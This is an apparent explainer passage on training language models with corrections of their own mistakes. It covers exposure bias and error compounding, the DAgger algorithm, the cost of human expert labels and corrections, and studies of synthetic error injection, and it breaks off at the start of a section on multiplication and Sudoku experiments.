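# Training language models on corrections of their own mistakes: what human labels cost and how far model-made corrections can replace them

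## Why a model trained on good text handles its own mistakes badly

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, most of it written by people, and then usually train it further on selected examples of good answers. This text contains few examples of the model's own mistakes or of how to recover from them. One remedy is to add error-correction data, which pairs a mistake the model made, in its context, with a correct continuation. People can write the continuations, but their time is expensive, so developers have tried to get them from software or other models instead.

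### Training and generation

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token training, the model receives the opening of an existing text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows more probable, then moves one token along. The model's input at the next position is again the real text, even if it predicted a different token. This is called teacher forcing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the later training on example answers, works the same way.

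During generation, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. There is no real text to replace a wrong token, so every token, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for all later ones. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that debates about language models often confuse generation with training, although the two fail in different ways.

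Research on language models borrows the term "policy", meaning a rule for choosing the next action, from work on robots and games. On-policy data comes from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data comes from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model, so books and expert answers are off-policy. Covariate shift is the gap between the situations a model is trained on and those its own outputs lead to. Researchers who work on text generation often call this gap exposure bias, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes as a mismatch that can lead to a cascade of errors.

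Super Mario Bros. provided an early, clear example. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to copy a planning program that played the game almost perfectly. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its games never showed what to do when Mario is right up against one. The controller sometimes ended up in that position and stayed there. More recordings of the planner did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

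In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models for the same weakness. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model had updated the total correctly, so a wrong total carried over from earlier did not count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters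 were nearly perfect when the earlier answers contained no errors, but they too got worse when errors were added.

The exceptions were Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering through reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the way it began, or that the models may do better because their earlier reasoning no longer appears in the input. Deleting the history also helped ordinary models, which gives the second explanation some support. Either way, the weakness depends on how developers train and run a model, and making the model larger is not enough to remove it.

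Perplexity, the standard measure of training progress, is based on the average next-token prediction and is of little use for detecting how badly a model handles its own mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), a study of text generators from the period of GPT-2, reported that errors accumulated as the generated text got longer and that perplexity did not reflect this.

### One correction record in full

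The record below is an invented one, with an arithmetic problem as the task.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | A full tank holds 240 litres. A pump removes 18 litres a minute for 7 minutes, and then a hose adds 9 litres a minute for 4 minutes. How much water is in the tank? |
| The model's correct steps | The pump removes 18 × 7 = 126 litres. The hose adds 9 × 4 = 36 litres. |
| The model's first wrong step | After pumping, the tank holds 240 − 126 = 124 litres. |
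| Correct continuation | That subtraction is wrong: 240 − 126 = 114. With the hose water the tank holds 114 + 36 = 150 litres. |

The model in training is the student, and the person or model that supplies the continuation is the teacher. Everything up to and including the wrong step is on-policy, because the student wrote it. That part serves only as input, and the student is trained to reproduce only the continuation, because otherwise it would also learn to write 124. The mistake has to stay in the record, because if it were replaced with 114, the student would practice subtraction but not recovering from a mistake.

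Records from real work can be much longer. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes one in which a student model spends 29 turns failing to find a software bug. A stronger model then takes over, finds the bug, and writes and tests a patch that solves the problem. The full sequence of steps, including tool results, is called a trajectory.

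A human label is any judgment that a person supplies for training. For the tank problem, a person could supply several other kinds of label, which carry less information than a written correction.

| Label | What the labeller supplies |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer, 160 litres, is wrong. |
| Marked error | The third step is the first wrong one. |
| Critique | The subtraction in the third step is off by ten. |
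| Preference label | Of two answers, one ending in 150 litres and the other in 160, the first is better. |

A verdict that an answer is wrong doesn't show where the error is, and even when the error is marked, the correction is still missing. The critique in this case nearly contains the correction, but somebody still has to write it out. A preference label marks one answer as better than another, but the better answer may still be wrong.

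### Whether errors compound

Suppose a model has a constant 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of its mistakes at other steps. A 100-step answer then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing no mistakes. For a 200-step answer, the probability is about 13%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the half-life, the length at which this probability falls to 50%, as about 70 tokens for a 1% error rate and about 700 for a 0.1% rate.

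Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this calculation famous as an argument against auto-regressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", he wrote on a lecture slide (LeCun, 2024). If e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, he argued, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. He included the condition "assuming independence of errors" in his slides for a seminar at New York University, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself.

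The formula counts an answer as lost at the first mistake, so it ignores any later repair. If the model immediately repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90, about 90% of 100-step answers then end with no unrepaired mistakes. This still assumes that mistakes are independent, and that repairs are too. Repairs also only slow the decay, and at 1,000 steps the figure is back to 37%.

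If a model can repair its mistakes later, its chance of being on track need not keep falling as the output gets longer. Miranda proposes to compare LeCun's formula with a process that switches between two states, on track and off track, with some chance of returning at every step. If a model leaves the track on 1% of steps and has a 10% chance per step of getting back, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91%. Miranda asks whether real systems behave this way but has not yet reported an answer.

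The assumption that errors are independent can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. It was too optimistic in the running-total experiment, where each mistake raised the chance of the next. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that it is too pessimistic, because only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context and the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such key tokens and errors occur only on those, at a rate of 1%, it has a 40% chance of being faultless, against 0.004% if every token carries the same 1% risk. But if key tokens make up a fixed share of the text, the chance of a faultless answer still falls exponentially with length. The slower decline that the researchers predict requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis. They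 concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) fitted a curve to measurements for arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with one right output. They attribute mistakes to small inaccuracies inside the model that build up until they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

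To recover from a mistake, a model must also have learned the right step. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if it has, a surrounding program can check the output, back up and try again. But they construct a simple path-finding task in which teacher forcing never teaches the crucial first move, because the model can easily copy the later moves from the part of the answer it has already been shown. Backtracking doesn't help on this task because the model hasn't learned the plan it needs.

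The forecast "doomed" has held up poorly. In the single-turn version of the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues measured 2,176 steps for GPT-5, a 2025 model, at an accuracy of at least 80%. Under LeCun's formula, that corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. The algebra is correct, but its result depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, which training can change.

### The DAgger algorithm

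Robotics researchers had a procedure for collecting corrections well before large language models existed. Ross and colleagues called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first student to copy the recordings.
2. Run the student and let its own actions determine which states it reaches.
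3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the states, paired with the expert's answers, to the dataset, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new student on the whole dataset and return to step 2. At the end, keep whichever student does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert may control the system part of the time, because a very weak student reaches states that later students will never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often worked best.

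The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn means a fall. A student trained only on a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps. Most of the laps looked alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the student almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The researchers also tested DAgger on reading handwritten words letter by letter, which is closer to text generation. A program trained with the previous letter always correct, as in teacher forcing, identified 83.6% of characters, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain is small, but there was little room for improvement because the previous letter is only a small part of the program's input.

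The theory compares how fast imitation error grows with T, the number of steps in the task. Each step carries a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the student departs from the expert in states the *expert* visits. For plain imitation,

expected cost of the student ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The square comes from T opportunities to make a first mistake, each of which may spoil up to T steps. Some problems really are this bad, so no one can tighten the bound in general. For DAgger the corresponding result is

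expected cost of the student ≤ cost of the expert + uTε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the average error of the best single student on the states that the *students* visited during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u stays small, doubling the length of the task doubles this error term, whereas the corresponding term for plain imitation could quadruple.

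The advantage depends on u being small, as it is in the tank problem, where an expert can repair the subtraction with one line. If a single action can ruin all the remaining steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also requires a bounded, strongly convex loss that is never lower than the rate of disagreement with the expert. It needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT if each round has unlimited trajectories, or on the order of (uT)² if each has only a few. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the bound can guide work on language models but is not guaranteed to hold for them.

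Later theory also gives better guarantees for plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses it with logarithmic loss, the loss used in next-token training. The analysis assumes an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a student flexible enough to match the expert exactly, and one set of weights for all steps. Under those conditions plain imitation error also grows only linearly, and querying the expert interactively brings no improvement without further assumptions. If the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense of u. A small student that copies a much larger teacher may also not be flexible enough to match it exactly. Foster and colleagues expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to explain,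 so the case for on-policy corrections rests more on results like the kart's than on the bounds.

Step 3 makes DAgger difficult in practice because each retrained student reaches new states, which the expert must then label. One lap of the kart track produced about 1,000 states, so the expert had to supply about 20,000 joystick positions over 20 rounds. The Mario experiment used 5,000 states a round, or 100,000 in all, and its expert was a program with full access to the game's internals. Recent adaptations, such as the one in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), also automate the expert, using a stronger language model. A human expert would have to read everything the student had written so far before correcting a single step, and do the same again for the next student.

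## What it costs people to find and correct a model's mistakes

Developers usually buy human labels from vendors, which recruit labellers and deliver finished records in batches. The cost depends on how long each record takes, what kind of expert has to write it and how often the developer needs a new set.

### How people produce one record

The developer first runs the model on a set of tasks and stores the outputs. A labeller who receives the tank problem notices that the answer is wrong, finds the faulty subtraction and writes the correct continuation. A second person then checks the record and accepts it or sends it back. For a problem this easy, the whole job might take five minutes.

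On harder tasks, noticing a mistake can take longer than correcting it. If reading one output takes r minutes and a share p of outputs contain a mistake, labellers spend an average of r/p minutes for each mistake they find. At ten minutes per output, that is 20 minutes when half the outputs are wrong, 100 minutes when one in ten is wrong and more than eight hours when one in 50 is wrong. Mistakes therefore take longer to find as the model improves. If the tasks have known answers, software can compare the model's final answers with them and send people only the outputs that don't match.

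Experts can also write tasks that provoke mistakes. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, describes experts who write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answer. Such tasks are getting harder to write, too. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the vendor Surge AI, writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then enters them into the latest ChatGPT, which solves them within half an hour.

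Long outputs take more time because the labeller has to confirm every step before the first wrong one. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct is the same task as looking for its first mistake. Developers sometimes exclude long work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe a large Nvidia labelling project that skipped responses of more than 2,000 words and conversations with more than 4,000 words of input, because they would have taken more effort than the vendors' contracts covered. A 29-turn debugging session with all its tool results could easily exceed these limits.

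A labeller has to be able to do the task to write a correction. Many people can recognize a good answer they could not have written, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as one of the main intuitions for why training on preference labels works so well.

Corrections can also become less useful when the model changes. Lambert explains that models differ in the patterns of their outputs, so preference labels are most useful on outputs from the current family of models. The same is true of written corrections, because each one addresses a particular mistake. If the developer retrains the model while labellers are still working, some of their corrections will address mistakes it no longer makes, and none will address its new ones. An expert's own answer to a question stays useful longer because it doesn't depend on any model's output. Developers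 can't always wait for the next model before ordering corrections, because vendors book mathematicians and programmers weeks in advance.

### Step labels in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, built PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on single steps in model-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Labellers could give a step one of three labels:

- Positive: the step is correct and reasonable, and it moves the solution forward.
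- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but makes no progress.
- Negative: any other step.

The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method.

In the first phase of the project, labellers judged several possible next steps at each point in a solution. If all of them were wrong, the labeller could write a step instead. This was the closest the project came to collecting written corrections, but solutions got stuck in long runs of sensible steps that made no progress, or in wrong steps that needed constant supervision. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, 5% of the final dataset.

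For the second phase, the researchers had the model write whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. They no longer wrote anything. This phase ran in ten rounds, and in each one the researchers chose the solutions as follows:

1. The model wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. Software picked out those with a wrong final answer.
3. A process reward model, which scores each step, ranked the wrong solutions by how correct they looked.
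4. Labellers received the ones with the highest scores.
5. The researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

Lightman and colleagues called the solutions they selected for labelling "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Each contains at least one bad step that the reward model rated too highly, so the model is likely to learn something from a human label. They estimate that selecting solutions this way makes each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. They got that figure by using a large reward model in place of human labellers, because repeating the collection with people would have cost too much.

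Even with this selection, 74% of the steps in the second phase were correct. A labeller has to approve the correct steps before reaching the mistake, so most of the work still went into confirming correct mathematics.

Quality control took further effort. Before the second phase, each labeller had to judge 30 test problems and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. Every round included 10 to 20 control problems, and the researchers removed labellers whose quality dropped too far. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, but discarded about a quarter of the labels because they came from control problems or from tasks that labellers could not complete. That left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training.

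The same model wrote all the solutions, so the labels did not become outdated during the project. But a developer who uses PRM800K today gets labels for an older model's mistakes.

### Written feedback and edits

HelpSteer3 covers requests that have no answer key, such as general questions and everyday programming. More than 7,000 labellers in over 80 countries wrote feedback on 81,642 responses from a range of models. Each piece of feedback was 50 to 250 words long and opened with a rating from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". For science and programming, labellers needed a relevant degree or work experience. Nvidia let them look things up online but forbade them to use language models.

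Three to five people judged each response, producing at least 245,000 pieces of feedback. Wang and colleagues kept only the feedback from the three people whose verdicts agreed most, because the outliers in early batches tended to be mistaken. This meant discarding up to two pieces of feedback per response. They also dropped cases in which those three people still disagreed widely.

A separate group of labellers then edited responses to fix the faults named in the feedback. They skipped responses that most labellers had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, and those that most had rated not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The group produced 14,461 edited responses, fewer than one for every five responses with feedback.

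At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they disliked. The general and science categories contain 6,044 good edits, and the researchers also have an earlier, rejected edit for 3,274 responses in those categories. Roughly half the edits therefore seem to have needed a second attempt. The rejected edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average. The researchers suspect this is because deleting text is easier than writing it.

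The rejected edits later proved useful for training. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the good edits alone, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original text, so a model can match most of the tokens in an edited response by copying the original. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward good edits over both rejected edits and unchanged copies, and the copying stopped. When the trained feedback and editing models revised Llama 3.3 70B's answers, its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 74.8.

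In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) measured how long different kinds of label take. Their labellers read Reddit posts and summaries of them by a version of GPT-3. For each post, the same person chose the better of two summaries, described the most important fault in a third and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens.

| Task | Average time |
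|---|---|
| Choose the better of two summaries | 61.5 seconds |
| Write feedback on a summary | 182.5 seconds |
| Write an ideal summary | 195.5 seconds |

These averages leave out times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. Feedback took three times as long as a preference label and only 7% less time than writing the summary. With such short texts, asking for a critique instead of a correction saves almost no human time. The saving is probably larger when the correction would run to several pages.

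Scheurer and colleagues had the model use human feedback to write five revisions of each faulty summary, used a model to select the best one, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the selected revisions. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the human summaries. Data collection and human evaluations cost $40,000 in total, so all three kinds of label together cost at most $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. Even on this simple task, a check with 17 labellers and ten posts found that two labellers agreed on which summary was better only 70% of the time.

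The group's earlier paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), reported roughly human-level summaries from only 100 samples of feedback. The researchers wrote that feedback themselves and took the human summaries for comparison from Reddit. In the later study, people preferred the hired labellers' summaries to the Reddit ones 72% of the time, so the earlier paper had compared its model with relatively weak human summaries. The earlier method for choosing the best revision also did no better than chance when many different labellers wrote the feedback.

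The datasets differ in how much of a correction they contain:

| Data | What people wrote or marked | Correct continuation? |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, first phase | Verdicts on possible next steps, and sometimes a step of their own | Sometimes, for a single step |
| PRM800K, second phase | Verdicts up to the first wrong step | No |
| HelpSteer3 feedback | Critiques | No |
| HelpSteer3 edits | Edited responses | Yes, as a revised version of the whole response |
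| Scheurer and colleagues | Preferences, critiques and ideal summaries | Yes, as a new summary |

None of these collections contains human-written continuations from a mistake left in the text, like the one in the tank record. In PRM800K, the labeller's step replaces the wrong one, and in HelpSteer3, an editor revises the response from the beginning. Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the post and the improved summary, without the faulty one. Getting human-written data in exactly the form DAgger requires would mean paying people at current rates to write it.

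### Expert pay and contract prices in 2026

The most widely quoted pay figures are self-reported by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. In CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor gives its average pay as $105 an hour. It advertises up to $350 for psychiatry experts and $50 for "generalists", who review a model's search results and look for errors. Dagens PS found an average of $111 on Mercor's website and reports that its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company it was about $125.

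Mercor also says that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 per person per day, or an hour and a quarter of work at the average of $105 an hour. Either most contractors work only a few hours a week or typical pay is lower than that average.

Advertised rates for specialists are often much higher. Bloomberg reported offers of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to the news site PYMNTS. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* mentions up to $250 for a dermatologist and $45 for a video editor. These are offers, some of them maximums, and do not show what people earned.

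AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is a check that does not rely on Mercor's own averages, although it comes from a commercial job site and also covers only advertised pay. In the four weeks to 4 December 2026, the median offer for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Pay can therefore vary more by vendor than by profession.

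Ordinary labelling pays far less. Dagens PS cites an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general, which Mercor compiled from the job sites Glassdoor, ZipRecruiter and Indeed. Dagens PS also describes a company that advertised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as about €3.

A developer also has to make sure that people do the work themselves. A Mercor spokeswoman says in the Mint article that the company requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique AI.

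Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example price for a smaller contract for preference labels. The vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the instructions and the labellers' understanding of them are still improving, and hopes to see a better model by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model. His example does not include a price per label, but the same money would buy far fewer written corrections because they take longer to produce.

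### Marking errors by machine

*When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of using a model for one stage of the labelling, locating the errors. The researchers built PsiloQA, a dataset of about 70,000 model answers to factual questions in 14 languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared each answer with a Wikipedia passage and a reference answer and marked the wrong words. The marking cost an estimated $535, or less than one cent per answer.

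For comparison, the researchers used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked claims that a model's source documents did not support. Its labellers had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour, and two of them judged each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error, but only 78.8% on which words were wrong. In the tank problem, two labellers could both find the mistake, yet one might mark only the number 124 and the other the whole equation. Someone would then have to decide where the correction should begin.

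Rykov and colleagues guess that marking the errors in RAGTruth's question-answering part cost about $3,000. That part has 5,934 answers, so each cost about 50 cents, more than 60 times as much as with GPT-4o. The true gap may be larger, because at $25 an hour, $3,000 buys 120 hours, or only 36 seconds for each of an answer's two labellers to read it and mark its errors. If they each needed three minutes, about the time it took to write feedback on a short Reddit summary, the marking would have cost close to $15,000.

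GPT-4o's marks were also fairly accurate. Three people with master's degrees marked 100 of the English answers. On average, 76.8% of the characters marked by either of two people were marked by both. By the same measure, GPT-4o scored 71.0% against the three people's combined marks. On another measure, average precision, GPT-4o scored 84.3% against the combined marks, while the people scored 80.1% against each other. With only 100 answers, these differences are too small to rank people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o also had the correct answer to compare with, which developers lack in much of the work they most need experts for. Neither dataset required its labellers, human or machine, to write corrections.

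### A budget for 10,000 corrections

If a developer wants 10,000 written corrections and already knows which outputs are wrong, an expert who needs 45 minutes to find the first error and write a correct continuation would take 7,500 hours. At $105 an hour, that costs $787,500 before overheads. The 45 minutes is an assumption for a technical problem that takes an expert some thought, and it is not based on a published measurement. The table shows how the total changes with the time and the hourly rate.

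| Time per correction | $31 an hour | $105 an hour | $300 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $77,500 | $262,500 | $750,000 |
| 45 minutes | $232,500 | $787,500 | $2,250,000 |
| 2 hours | $620,000 | $2,100,000 | $6,000,000 |

A general labeller at $31 may not be able to correct the mistakes that a developer would hire a specialist at $300 to fix, so the columns are not interchangeable.

If a second expert spends 15 minutes checking each record, that adds $262,500 to the $787,500. If one record in five fails the check and needs a full rewrite and a second check, that adds another $210,000, for a total of $1.26 million. The failure rate is another assumption, and it is low compared with Nvidia's early experience with editors.

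Customers also pay the vendor's share on top of what contractors receive. Dagens PS reports that Mercor's gross revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year in June. Its payments to contractors, at $4 million a day, come to about $1.46 billion a year. If the two figures are comparable, customers pay about $1.37 for every dollar that reaches a contractor, which raises the original $787,500 to about $1.08 million. This is only a rough guide, because both figures are Mercor's own and do not refer to exactly the same period.

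Repeated rounds of correction cost much more. If a developer follows DAgger and every round needs 10,000 corrections, five rounds cost $3.9 million in expert pay alone. Lambert mentions that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and 14 rounds of corrections on this scale would cost $11 million. A developer could instead divide the 10,000 corrections among five rounds and keep the total at $787,500, but each version of the model would get only 2,000 new corrections, and the vendor would have to bring the same experts back five times.

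All of this assumes that the developer has an answer key or some other cheap way to tell which outputs are wrong. If experts have to find the mistakes by reading, at ten minutes per output, finding 10,000 mistakes costs $350,000 when half the outputs are wrong, $1.75 million when one in ten is wrong, and $8.75 million when one in 50 is wrong. If the model improved over three rounds, with one round at each of these error rates, the developer would pay $10.85 million to find the mistakes and $2.4 million to correct them.

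## Training on artificial mistakes

A program can produce error-correction data at almost no cost if the developer already has correct solutions. It copies a solution, replaces one step with a wrong version and puts the original step after it as the correction. Researchers call this synthetic error injection. No labeller has to find or correct the mistake, because the program inserted it and still has the original step.

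If a program changed 114 to 124 in a correct solution to the tank problem, the record could look exactly like the one built on the student's own mistake. But the student might never make that mistake, or might make it only in other sums. Artificial mistakes are off-policy because they come from a program instead of the student. The two most detailed studies of them reach different conclusions about whether they teach a model to correct itself.

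### One record and its loss mask

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with 1234 × 5678. The solution multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678 and adds the results. The program inserts a faulty carry into the first addition.

| Part of the record | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|
| 1234 times 8, 7, 6 and 5 gives 9872, 8638, 7404 and 6170. | Yes |
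| 9872 + 86380 = 106252 | No |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9872 + 86380 = 96252 | Yes |
| 96252 + 740400 = 836652, and 836652 + 6170000 = 7006652 | Yes |

The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Here p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and mₜ is the loss mask. The mask is 0 for tokens in the wrong step and 1 for all others, so the wrong step serves only as input, as in the tank record.

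The idea of training on artificial mistakes comes from robotics. Wu and colleagues describe a self-driving system that learned only from correct driving and gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, a case of covariate shift. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the simulated camera during training and teaching the system to steer back.

### Mistakes in pretraining data

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on program-generated maths problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as how many backpacks of each kind are in a school's classrooms. Results wrap around to stay between 0 and 22, so the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is deciding what to compute next. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

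The researchers used a program to insert mistakes of this kind. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability, it named a quantity that the model could not compute yet and added a special marker that means "go back". After each mistake, it applied the same probability again, so several mistakes could come before one correct step. At a probability of 50%, a solution contains on average one mistake per correct step. Each wrong step stops after the name of the quantity, so the inserted mistakes never include a wrong number.

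Ye and colleagues tried mistake probabilities from 1% to 50%. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the data with more mistakes contained fewer problems. Training problems needed at most 15 operations in one set and 21 in the other, and test problems needed up to 23 and 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | 23 operations | 32 operations | Average of all tests | Average with masking |
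|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 84.0% | 91.8% | – |
| 5% | 83.9% | 86.9% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

These figures are the best of two training runs and two ways of generating answers. Almost all the improvement came on problems longer than those in training, because the model trained without mistakes already solved more than 99% of the shorter ones.

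Masking made little difference to accuracy because, as Ye and colleagues explain, the inserted mistakes are spread over many possibilities. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples contain a mistake there. Each right continuation then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation still picks a right one. Models trained with a 20% chance of mistakes went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At 50%, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number.

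The accuracy figures don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. The rise from 77.7% to 91.6% is about 14 more correct solutions per 100 problems, which 0.3 corrections per problem could account for. But the model may also have learned from the data which quantities it can't compute yet, and so made fewer mistakes in the first place.

Detecting mistakes and retrying did not match the best of these results. Ye and colleagues took a model trained only on correct solutions and added a detector that used the model's internal state to find mistakes. Whenever the detector found one, the model generated the step again. This raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems from 78% to about 80%. With a perfect detector and up to 50 retries, accuracy reached 87%, which is higher than that of the model trained with a 5% chance of mistakes but lower than that of the models trained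 with 10% or more.

### Cheaper mistakes and later training

Ye and colleagues' program needs information about which quantities depend on which, and ordinary maths data do not include it. They therefore also tried a simpler method, which takes the name of a quantity from a later step in the same solution and treats it as a mistake. Some of these are not real mistakes, because the model could already have computed the quantity. At a 10% rate, the average was 95.5%, as good as with real mistakes. At 50%, it fell to 74.6%, far below the 91.8% of the model trained without mistakes, whereas raising the rate of real mistakes helped.

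Developers often start from a finished model, so the researchers also tested whether they could introduce corrections only at fine-tuning. They used LoRA, a common method that needs little compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With a 20% chance of mistakes, LoRA produced averages between 85.2% and 92.9%, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning. Masking raised the average from 85.2% to 90.5% with the smallest version of LoRA.

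Fine-tuning all the weights worked, with an average of 96.9%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. It did no better than using the same total number of tokens to pretrain with mistakes from the beginning. Ye and colleagues strongly discourage developers from teaching correction through fine-tuning, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that LoRA is not enough and that full fine-tuning works with a great deal of training.

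*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a more practical task, turning questions into database queries. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for 9,135 training examples, and a program inserted steps from later in the reasoning as mistakes. The researchers then continued to train all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model. On a test of whether its queries return the right results, the model scored 54.7% without mistakes in the data and 58.7% with a 20% chance of mistakes. Rates of 40% and 50% gave smaller gains, perhaps because some of the inserted steps were not really wrong.

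LoRA reached only 50.1% on this task. But Raczkowska and colleagues compared this result with full training on correct data and reported no LoRA run on correct data, so LoRA may have been too limited to learn the task. They also found that the model was less confident just before it went back than just after, and took this as proof that it had learned to correct itself. A model that only imitated the format of the data could show the same pattern, because the inserted steps were random and so hard to predict.

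### Injected errors in multiplication and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, with about one billion each. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which, at every step, at least one empty cell has only one possible number. For each model and task, they trained one version on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four injected errors.

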